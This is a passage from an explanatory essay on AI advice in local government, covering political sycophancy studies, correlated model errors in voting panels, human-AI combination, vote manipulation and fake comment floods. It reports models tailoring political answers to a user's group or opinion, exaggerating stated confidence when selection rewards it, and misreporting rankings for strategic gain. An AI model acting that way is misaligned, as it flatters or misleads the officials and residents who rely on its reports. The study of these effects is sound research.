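Political sycophancy means shifting an answer towards the user's stated identity or opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas. Each model read a neutral news item and gave its view. In some versions, the instructions described the user as belonging to an American political group, such as "Committed Conservatives". In others, the user gave a left-wing or right-wing opinion, and some versions included both. Three language models scored each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

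All 13 models shifted towards the politics they associated with the user's group, even when the user had stated no opinion. The table shows the gap between the replies to right-wing and left-wing users for three of the models.

| Model | Gap when the user states a group | Gap when the user states an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

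Kimi's replies moved away from users' opinions but strongly towards the views of their groups. When a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi's reply moved 6.9 points to the right. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to a user's group tended to respond least to the user's opinion, so an office that tested for only one of these effects would often choose a model that fails a test for the other.

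A user's stated opinion influences a model's replies more visibly than the user's group does. The share of replies that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18 to 38 per cent when the user gave an opinion, but only to 30 per cent when the model knew the user's group. An official who has told a model only where she works and which party runs the council may therefore get a slanted answer that reads as balanced. Giving the model its own political persona doesn't help much. In the five models tested this way, it changed the model's starting position but hardly affected how far users could move it.

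The experiment probably exaggerates how much a user's identity affects replies in ordinary use, because it told the models they were writing for a person with the described background, which encourages tailored replies. It used American politics and single exchanges, and GPT-4.1 wrote the dilemmas. Language models also scored the replies, and on a sample of 100 their scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.63). However, Fu and colleagues think that a long conversation might produce larger shifts, because a model can yield gradually.

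### A test routine

An office can check for these problems on its own question before relying on the answer:

1. Write down the facts, objectives and options, and make the model finish with one of three answers, such as "close", "keep" or "uncertain". Use a new conversation each time, with any memory of past conversations switched off.
2. Ask the unchanged question 20 times. Record the most common answer and how often the others appear.
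3. Change one thing, ask another 20 times, and record how often the advice differs from that common answer. Then restore the original and change something else.

The official can vary her stated politics, her stated opinion, the direction of the question, the order of the options, the wording of gains and losses, and the model. When changing her stated politics, she should try both sides and keep every fact the same. To reverse the question, she can replace "Should we close the home?" with "Should we keep the home open?" If the model answers yes to both, it is agreeing with whatever the question proposes.

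The order in which options are listed can change a model's advice. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that reversing two options changed a model's verdict in 14.3 per cent of pairs of ambiguous moral scenarios. Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss has a larger effect. For example, the council could say that 27 of 30 residents would find a place nearby or that 3 would not. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that changes of this kind altered the advice in 32 per cent of 6,644 sets of questions. Most commonly, the models were uncertain when the question described gains and said no when it described losses. They rarely went from yes to no. Putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the changes from 34 to 7 per cent, so an office should always state both the number of people who would benefit and the number who would not.

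Suppose the model usually advises closing the home, and the log looks like this:

| Change | Different advice, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Options in reverse order | 3 |
| Asker is a conservative | 2 |
| Asker is a progressive | 6 |
| "Keep open?" instead of "close?" | 11 |
| Another company's model | 17 |

Changing the order of the options or making the asker conservative has no visible effect, since even the unchanged question gets different advice twice. The 6 different answers for a progressive asker could easily be chance, so the official should run that version another 50 times. But the direction of the question clearly matters, and another company's model usually gives different advice. The official should therefore stop treating the answer as a recommendation and ask both models which facts and weights would change their advice. If one answer assumes that residents will find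 places nearby and the other doesn't, somebody can telephone the other homes to check.

A model can give consistent advice that is wrong. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, further training cut the effect of order to 6.6 per cent, but the model became more willing to accept the user's framing of a problem. Claude's six answers on Spanish pensions were nearly identical, and all were far below what Spain spends. The routine can reveal that a recommendation is fragile, but it will miss a model that is wrong in the same way every time, and may also miss one that somebody has deliberately steered.

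### Human advisers are biased too

Defenders of AI advice can fairly reply that civil servants have political views, consultants want the next contract, and both tell ministers what they want to hear. None of the audits of models on budgets, economics, Romanian law and sycophancy included human advisers in the same tests, so they can't show that models are worse. Models are also much easier to test, because a researcher can ask one the same question 140 times while posing as different people.

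An official usually knows more about a human adviser than about a language model. Lucau and Voicu point out that a politician can look at an adviser's record, affiliations and commitments, while a model's training is hidden and its biases can change from one version to the next. An office that has tested a model should therefore test it again after every update. A human adviser also knows that she may lose her job if she invents a legal reference.

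People may not correct for a model's bias even when they hold different views. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe 2024 experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a politically biased model. Their budgets moved towards the model's position regardless of their own party. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect but did not remove it.

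The largest difference between human advisers and a language model comes from scale. Suppose 300 councils face the same question, and each has its own adviser who is wrong 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. About 90 councils will make a mistake, and they can learn from the 210 that did not. If all 300 use one model that is wrong on 30 per cent of questions, the average number of mistakes is the same, but whenever the model is wrong, every council makes the same mistake and none can learn from a neighbour that chose differently. Human advisers are never fully independent, since many read the same reports and went to the same universities, but they seldom all change their advice at once, as can happen when a company updates a model that every council uses.

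An office that buys models from different companies may still get similar advice. In the Spanish budgets, the two most similar models were Claude, which is American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese. Their allocations had a correlation of 0.99, although GPT-4o's were noticeably different from both. An office needs to know whether two models tend to make the same mistakes before counting them as two opinions.

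## Combining human and machine judgments

Suppose a council wants to know whether a 20-mile-an-hour limit would cut injuries by at least a fifth. It could ask its road engineers, several language models, or both, and go with the majority. The question has a correct answer, so a larger panel might be right more often. But adding models helps only if they are right often enough and don't all make the same mistakes.

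### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem has five conditions, which Karge (2026) lists in *Bridging Dependence*:

- There are exactly two options, and one of them is correct.
- Each juror votes for exactly one option.
- Each juror is right more often than wrong.
- All jurors are equally likely to be right.
- Jurors err independently, so one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

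If an odd-numbered jury meets these conditions, the chance that its majority is right rises as the jury grows, approaching 100 per cent.

Three engineers who are each right 70 per cent of the time show why. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 34.3 per cent, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1 per cent, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. Two more engineers can change the result only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. The chance that they overturn a correct majority is 44.1% × 0.3² = 4.0 per cent. Exactly one of the first three is right 18.9 per cent of the time, so the chance that they overturn a wrong majority is 18.9% × 0.7² = 9.3 per cent. Adding them therefore raises the majority's accuracy by 5.3 points, to 83.7 per cent. Each further pair raises it again, and a majority of 11 is right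 92 per cent of the time. If each engineer were right only 40 per cent of the time, adding more would lower the majority's accuracy, and a majority of 11 would be right 25 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the council adds language models that are each right 80 per cent of the time.

| Added to three engineers | Correct majorities overturned | Wrong majorities overturned | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
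| Nothing | – | – | 78.4% |
| Two independent models | 1.8% | 12.1% | 88.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 8.8% | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| Four copies of one model | 15.7% | 17.3% | 80.0% |

Two copies of a model that is wrong 20 per cent of the time make the same mistakes, so both are wrong 20 per cent of the time. Two independent models with that error rate are both wrong only 4 per cent of the time, so they overturn far fewer correct majorities among the engineers. If four copies join three engineers, the copies have four of the seven votes, and the panel is right exactly when the model is, however the engineers vote.

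Adding less able jurors can also make the majority less accurate, even if they are independent and better than chance. If three jurors are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Adding two who are each right 55 per cent of the time would lower that to 84.7 per cent.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Real panels fall between independent judges and copies. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

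Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from averaging numbers. Suppose nine forecasters are each typically off by 10 when they predict the number of injuries. If their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts is typically off by 10/√9, or about 3.3. If the correlation between their errors is 0.39, the nine count as 2.2 effective votes, and the average is typically off by 10/√2.2, or about 6.8. Adding more forecasters with the same correlation can't bring the council above 1/0.39, or about 2.6 effective votes.

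In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had a panel of nine language models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Because the models' errors were correlated, the panel was worth only 2.18 independent votes. Its majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent for nine independent judges with the same error rates. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with most people was not always clearly wrong. This makes the correlation harder to interpret, but the nine models still can't be treated as nine independent opinions.

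Newer models are more accurate but share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to a prompt. The three were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company.

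A panel with more effective votes is more independent but not necessarily more accurate. In the example with the engineers, adding four copies of a model reduces the effective votes from 3 to 2.6, yet accuracy rises slightly because the model is more accurate than the engineers. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was slightly less accurate than that of the three models above on one set of questions (91.5 per cent against 93.3) and more accurate on another (71.3 per cent against 68.0).

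Shared errors also set a limit on what any number of votes can achieve. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. For a very large panel whose members are each right with probability p, their formula is:

Lowest possible error of the majority = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

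Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. ρ is the correlation in the judges' underlying tendency to err, which is usually higher than the correlation between their errors. For openly available models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. At that level, the majority of an unlimited number of judges, each right 80 per cent of the time, would still be wrong 14 per cent of the time. Asking one model the same question three times and taking the majority answer made almost no difference.

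Engineers and models can share errors too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that both may rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. If the council's engineers learned from a flawed study of speed limits, a model trained on that study is unlikely to correct their mistake.

### When people see the machine's answer first

Consulting an AI model before voting makes people's errors more alike. Karge describes a mathematical model of this effect, in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgment. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is π². So if nine officials each copy the same language model half the time, their votes have a correlation of 0.25 and are worth three independent votes.

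In a large group, even less copying can do serious damage. Suppose thousands of officials are each right 70 per cent of the time on their own, and each copies the model on 30 per cent of questions. When the model is wrong, an official gets the answer right only by not copying and then judging correctly, which has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent. The majority is then almost certainly wrong, so the group is right only when the model is, even though its members use their own judgment on most questions. The same happens whenever they copy on more than two-sevenths of questions, or about 29 per cent.

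Experiments on people with AI advisers show that over-reliance on the machine is common, and that the opposite mistake is common too. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, which puts different tasks on one scale. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

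| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Doctors do not always benefit much from using a model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

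Two later papers gave reasons to think the 2024 result was too pessimistic. *Confirmation bias* (2025) noted that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that most of the original studies lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether they had been right. Combinations did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback, although the evidence is tentative.

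Newer experiments nevertheless show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They had a model from another company audit the work, but they acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors.

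This does not mean that a council should rely only on people or only on machines. "The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because the council would need to know in advance which is better at its question. The 2024 analysis is also weak evidence about voting. In more than 95 per cent of its cases, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, whereas a voting panel collects separate answers and combines them by a fixed rule.

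### Comparing ways to combine judgments

In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested such panels on news headlines. Half the headlines were genuine, and the other half had the groups swapped, for example "men" for "women". People and 18 language models rated how likely each headline was to be true. The researchers then formed groups of eight and combined the ratings in three ways.

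| Group of eight | Equal weights | Weights by track record | Weights by track record on each topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| High-scoring models | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and high-scoring models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

The average person was right only 55 per cent of the time, yet groups that mixed people and models did best under all three methods. The models tended to be wrong about the same headlines, while people's errors varied more. Models were also more likely to rate good news as true when it was about white people than when it was about African Americans, and averaging their answers did not remove this bias. Mixed groups with weights for each topic showed no significant bias. However, the study used only one set of headlines, and its models are now old. Learning the weights also required correct answers on the same topics, which a council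 will rarely have.

If judges err independently, the best weight for each judge's vote is the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 to 1 and a weight of 1.39, while an engineer who is right 70 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.85. With three engineers and one model, the panel should therefore follow the model if at least one engineer agrees with it. The panel is then right 84.7 per cent of the time, the same as with two copies of the model and equal votes, because the second copy added no information but happened to give the model enough weight to prevail with one engineer's support.

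Weighting votes by track record requires a lot of data. If the council compared the model with one engineer on 50 past questions, the model would fail to score higher about one time in seven, despite being right 10 percentage points more often on average. Equal votes are safer when records are short. Weighting also does little to correct errors that judges share. Kohli found that established weighting methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

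Whatever the weights, people should record their own answers before seeing anyone else's. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on human groups in which pooling independent judgments improved accuracy. Once people saw each other's answers, the range of opinions narrowed, the group's error grew and its members became overconfident. The council can still let engineers revise their answers after seeing the model's, as long as it keeps both versions and can later check which were better.

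Discussion can also make models less accurate. In the thesis *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models use search results to determine how 1,189 events had turned out. Combining their separate answers, weighted by stated confidence, gave the correct outcome 83.4 per cent of the time, one percentage point more than the best single model. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76 per cent, because confidently wrong models led correct ones to change their answers. The models agreed with high confidence on 47 per cent of the questions, and 97.9 per cent of those answers were correct. This implies an accuracy of about 71 per cent on the remaining questions, which Kota would send to people.

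A council with a small staff could use the same idea. It would ask one engineer and one model separately, and call in a second engineer only if they disagreed. With the accuracies used above and independent errors, this method would be right 82.6 per cent of the time and need the second engineer for 38 per cent of questions. Three engineers voting without a model would take more time and be right less often.

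Forecasting is a harder test than judging past events. Abels and Lenaerts cite 2024 experiments by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which groups of language models forecast about as accurately as human crowds and improved when given the human crowd's median forecast. Policy forecasts are also hard to check. The council can test a forecast of injuries under the new limit only if it adopts the limit, so it will never learn how accurate its forecasts were for the policies it rejected.

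The council can also divide the questions between people and AI instead of combining their answers. Suppose half its questions are about local conditions and half are about published research. Engineers are right 90 per cent of the time on local questions and 60 per cent on research, and the model's rates are the reverse. Each is right 75 per cent of the time overall, but giving each the questions it is better at raises this to 90 per cent. *AutoAnalysis* found that combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, but this was an exploratory comparison between different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the result. The method also depends on whether the council can tell the two kinds of question apart.

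A simple majority is often the wrong threshold. If the panel is checking whether a bridge is safe, closing a safe bridge for a day does far less harm than leaving a dangerous one open, so two warnings out of seven might be enough to close it. Li and Hai found that setting the threshold according to the harm from each kind of error and the measured correlations reduced losses by about 16 per cent compared with majority voting. Most of that gain came from accounting for harm, which a council can estimate without any statistics on correlation.

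### Why larger panels look more divided

A council that adds AI advisers to its panel should expect more disagreement, even if every adviser is good. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) call a panel visibly divided if at least two advisers are on each side. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, but the panel is visibly divided 61 per cent of the time.

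As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become almost certain, but at different rates. Each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)) and the chance of a nearly unanimous panel by roughly p, where p is each adviser's accuracy. The two factors are equal when 4(1 − p) = p, so when accuracy is 80 per cent.

| Accuracy of each adviser | Factor for a wrong majority | Factor for near-unanimity | Panel size at which a split first becomes at least as likely as a correct majority |
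|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 70% | 0.92 | 0.70 | 14 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.75 | 32 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | Never |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.90 | Never |

Advisers can fall below the 80 per cent boundary and still be useful on a panel. If 14 advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time, and the advisers visibly disagree on many of the questions it gets right.

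A narrow majority is still weaker evidence than a wide one. If the advisers are independent and each is right with probability p, the odds that the majority is right depend only on its margin, and equal (p / (1 − p)) to the power of that margin. For an 8–6 split among advisers who are right 70 per cent of the time, the odds are (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, so the majority is right 84.5 per cent of the time. The council would have equally good evidence if it had asked only two of these advisers and they had agreed.

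Shared errors can make a panel look more united than it should. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 32 per cent of the sentence pairs. If all the pairs had been equally hard, nine independent judges of the same average accuracy would have all agreed on only about 3 per cent. Some pairs were easy, which explains part of the agreement, but the unanimous answers were still wrong 9 per cent of the time. A council should therefore worry more about a panel that never disagrees on hard questions than about one that sometimes splits. Councillors would benefit most from seeing, beside a panel's vote, how often the majority was right in past votes with the same margin.

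### The diversity argument

In 2004, the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page argued that a diverse group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best individual solvers. In their model, each solver has a method for moving from one possible solution to a better one, and stops when the method finds no improvement. The members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped.

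For example, suppose the best road designer gets stuck on one mediocre junction layout. A weaker designer gets stuck on five layouts, but knows how to improve the one that stops the best designer. Ten designers who all think like the best one will get stuck on the same layout she does, but she and the weaker designer together will get past it.

Hong and Page proved that, under their assumptions, a large random group drawn from a big enough pool of solvers will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the pool's best solvers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the assumptions already contain the conclusion. Hong and Page assume that for every solution except the best, some solver can improve on it, so a random group that includes every type of solver cannot get stuck before reaching the best solution. They also make the pool so large that the group of the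 best consists of copies of one solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. Thompson concluded that we can learn nothing from the theorem about the value of diversity in real groups.

Her criticism is convincing for people, because a country's ten best engineers do not think identically. It is weaker for language models, because a council could fill a panel with copies of the best one. Less accurate members can improve a panel of leading models, as people did in the headline experiment despite being much less accurate than the models. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding the five small models to the six leading ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent on one set of questions and from 67.3 to 71.3 per cent on the other. But a new member may cause more mistakes than it fixes, and Hemmatian and colleagues report that diversity helps a group only up to a point, after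 which it causes friction. A council can test a candidate on past questions by counting how often it would have corrected the panel and how often it would have led it to a wrong answer.

### Why this works for facts and not for values

The council cannot use any of these methods to decide whether preventing ten injuries is worth an extra minute on every journey. The jury theorem starts from the chance that a juror is right, but a resident who votes for quieter streets is expressing a preference, which is not right or wrong. The council is trying to find out what residents want. Adding four models' votes to those of three residents would outvote the residents without bringing the council closer to a correct answer.

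Correlation also means something different for preferences than for forecasts. If a thousand residents copy one newspaper's forecast of injuries, the council has roughly one independent forecast. But if the newspaper persuades a thousand residents to want quieter streets, each of them now has that preference, and the council should count all their votes in full.

Even if questions about values have correct answers too, as moral realists believe, the theorem helps only if jurors are right more often than not, and there is no agreed set of answers to test them against. If most people or most models shared a moral blind spot, a larger jury would be more likely to reach the wrong answer.

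The council should therefore ask its panel how many injuries the limit would prevent and how much time it would add, and leave it to residents or their representatives to weigh one against the other.

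## Protecting the process from manipulation

A council that lets residents weigh injuries against travel time needs to know that the answers are really the residents' own. Participants can misreport what they want. Outside groups can submit opinions that no resident holds, and whoever runs or supplies the software can bias its results. An AI system can also talk people into a position. Most defences cost money or reduce privacy or genuine participation, so a council should work out which threat it faces before choosing one.

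### False rankings

In the welfare budget example, training narrowly wins the Borda count. The 40 citizens who rank rent support first rank training second and home care third. Each time one of them falsely ranks training last, training loses a point and home care gains one.

| Rent supporters who rank training last | Rent support | Training | Home care | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 110 | 85 | Training |
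| 10 | 105 | 100 | 95 | Rent support |
| 25 | 105 | 85 | 110 | Home care |

If ten of the 40 people who favor rent support submit false rankings, rent support wins although nobody's preferences have changed. The tactic works if between 6 and 19 of them take part. If more than 20 do, home care wins, which is the option all 40 like least. Training supporters could also respond to the ten false rankings. If 11 of the 35 ranked home care first, it would win despite coming last on the true rankings, and they would prefer that to rent support winning.

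Choosing a different rule doesn't remove the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers every rule that picks one winner from three or more options without using chance. If every option can win under some set of votes, and one person doesn't always decide the outcome, a voter will sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

The theorem doesn't cover how hard it is to find and carry out such a move. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a 1989 argument that manipulation is a real threat only when the right false vote is easy to compute. The rent supporters would also need to know roughly how everyone else will vote, and to get enough people to misreport but not too many. AI makes both easier. A model that predicts absent citizens' votes can predict opponents' votes just as well, and an assistant that talks to all 40 rent supporters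 could ask only ten of them to misreport.

### Do language models misreport?

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find false ballots that get them a better result. A model is given its true preference ranking, the voting rule and the ballots of four other voters, then casts a vote. A program tries every possible ballot to check whether a false one would have helped. This is true in half of the 600 elections, and in the rest the model can't do better than voting honestly.

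The paper gives rates for ballots filled in at random but doesn't yet report results for any language model. Random ballots succeed in 22 per cent of the elections where misreporting can help the voter. In the elections where it can't, 93 per cent of random ballots are pointless misreports. A model with any skill at strategic voting should succeed well over 22 per cent of the time and misreport pointlessly far less than 93 per cent of the time. A city that lets AI representatives vote should care about both rates, because a successful misreport harms other voters and a mistaken one can harm the person the model represents.

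*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested AI models on a related task, matching people to jobs or schools. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submitted rankings on behalf of job seekers, students and parents. Under deferred acceptance, a method in which applicants can't gain by misreporting, the models' rankings were truthful 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for people in an earlier experiment. Under a variant that sometimes rewards misreporting, the rankings were truthful 87 per cent of the time for the models and about 70 per cent for people.

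The models were much less honest under the Boston mechanism, which makes each acceptance final immediately, so an applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full. Misreporting often helped the models there but often backfired under the variant of deferred acceptance. This suggests that they responded to incentives, but not always competently. They also knew everyone's preferences, which makes misreporting easier than it would be in a real city.

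Advisers can misreport confidence as well as preferences. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had a language model restate its confidence in answers it had already given. When only the most confident answers would be selected, stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. A council that gives more weight to confident forecasts therefore rewards exaggeration. It can instead penalise each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An adviser who thinks an event 70 per cent likely then expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for claiming 90 per cent. This works only when the outcome eventually becomes known.

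### Voting rules that are harder to game

Some voting rules are harder to manipulate with false rankings than others. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods in elections with 5 to 21 voters, using only partial information about the other votes. The networks easily learned to exploit the Borda count. The most resistant methods overall were Minimax and Split Cycle, which both compare options in pairs.

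Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. In the budget example, rent support loses to home care with 60 votes against it, training loses to rent support with 65 against it, and home care loses to training with 75 against it, so rent support wins. The training supporters could change the result by ranking home care first, but 16 of them would have to do it, whereas six false rankings are enough under the Borda count.

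Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Six training supporters could eliminate their own favourite and make home care win by ranking home care first. Holliday and colleagues found that networks with partial information rarely managed to vote strategically in this way, although an ideal manipulator with full information would benefit from doing so. If AI makes good forecasts of other people's votes widely available, instant runoff may lose some of its protection against manipulation.

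A city can resist manipulation more easily when residents are choosing a single number. Suppose five residents want to spend £2, £3, £5, £6 and £9 million on rent support. If the city takes the average, £5 million, the resident who wants £9 million can raise it to £7.2 million by asking for £20 million. The city can prevent this by taking the median, also £5 million, which the same request wouldn't change. Some auctions also make honest bidding the best strategy, but *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that such guarantees cover only restricted problems. Few voters know Minimax, and people may reasonably distrust a rule they can't follow.

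### Floods of comments

Suppose 300 of 1,000 comments on the speed limit favour it. If an outside group adds 200 machine-written comments in favour, the share rises from 30 to about 42 per cent, and another 200 would bring it to 50 per cent. As with self-selection, a tool such as Consult would report the wrong share even if it summarised the comments perfectly.

Fake public comments are older than language models. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on how internet providers treat traffic. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). A broadband industry campaign had paid for millions of them.

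The clearest British case is the government's 2023 consultation on tobacco and vaping. Of 118,756 responses, the Department of Health and Social Care identified 90,835 as fraudulent, and nearly all of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6 per cent supported the restrictions, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026). If the department had counted every response, support would have appeared to be about 19 per cent. The academics who studied the case could not establish who was responsible. Most of the evidence concerns repeated multiple-choice answers, which a program much simpler than the "AI bots" described in news reports could produce.

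In California, the effect on the decision is harder to judge. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments*, reported that the board received more than 20,000 comments against a proposed fee on gas appliances through a platform that advertises itself as AI-powered. The board usually gets a handful of comments on an item. It rejected the proposal. Agency insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the outcome, but one member gave the cost to households as the reason for her vote.

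The agency wrote to about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment. These replies show a problem, but there are too few to measure its extent. Even if the people who replied were typical, the share of false names could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The agency also did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails. An opinion article, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), describes residents elsewhere in California and in North Carolina who denied sending messages in their names.

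A Bloomberg investigation in 2026 found more than 12,000 apparently manufactured comments supporting a US Labor Department plan on retirement savings. The comments followed five templates and arrived in nearly equal daily numbers, and some carried the names of dead people (The Daily Beast, *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People*). In the British case, the giveaways were duplicated wording and rapid submissions from a few internet addresses. A current language model can easily word every submission differently. The known cases are only those that investigators caught, so they are little help in estimating how common better-disguised campaigns are.

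### What it costs to keep floods out

The simplest defence is to accept only one submission per person. Chris Schmitz, a researcher quoted in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls this a "really obvious" way to stop flooding. A council has to check people's identities to enforce the limit. Asking for a name and address is not enough, since several campaigns appear to have used real people's names and addresses.

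Identity checks also deter genuine respondents, some groups more than others. Suppose a check blocks all 200 fake comments but deters a third of the 300 residents who favour the speed limit and a tenth of the 700 who don't. The council then receives 200 comments in favour and 630 against, so support appears to be 24 per cent. That is closer to the true 30 per cent than the 42 per cent recorded with the fake comments, but still too low. Checks also discourage people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as a care worker reporting on her employer. One solution is to have a separate body confirm that each respondent is a resident, without passing the name to the council.

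Software that screens for suspicious comments is less intrusive but removes some genuine ones. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the 200 fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 1,000 genuine comments would remove 190 fakes and 50 genuine comments. A comment is genuine if a real person chose to send it, so the software should not treat machine-written text as proof of fraud. A resident who finds writing difficult may have asked a language model for help.

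An agency can also refuse to treat comments as votes. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the main US law on rulemaking doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, only the substance of the arguments. Under this approach, 200 copies of an argument count for no more than one. But staff still have to read all 200 if the wording differs, and elected politicians are likely to notice the total whatever the law requires.

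A survey of randomly chosen residents is much harder to flood because only invited people can answer, and it also reduces self-selection. With 200 replies, the estimate would typically be within about six percentage points of the true figure if the people who decline are similar to those who accept. The council would have to pay for the survey and still need the open consultation to collect people's reasons.

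### Control by operators and suppliers

The people who run a process can change its result without adding a single false vote. Suppose the city adds a fourth programme to the budget ballot, almost identical to rent support, and everyone ranks it just below rent support. With four options, the Borda count gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Rent support now scores 205, while training and home care score 145 each and the copy scores 105. Rent support has replaced training as the winner, and every ballot is honest. (The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, would not reward the copy in this way.)

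Question wording gives an operator similar power. "Would you accept longer journeys to prevent injuries?" and "Would you accept slower traffic on quiet streets?" could describe the same speed limit and get different answers. The council can have both sides approve the wording, or give each version to a random half of the respondents. The second method is less precise. With 500 people per version, a difference between the versions of less than about six percentage points could be due to chance.

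Instructions to a model are harder for the public to see. If an operator tells a summariser to concentrate on the main points, the summary may leave out the three wheelchair users' objection to speed humps. Instructions to AI representatives can change many votes at once, as the experiments with delegates and trustees showed.

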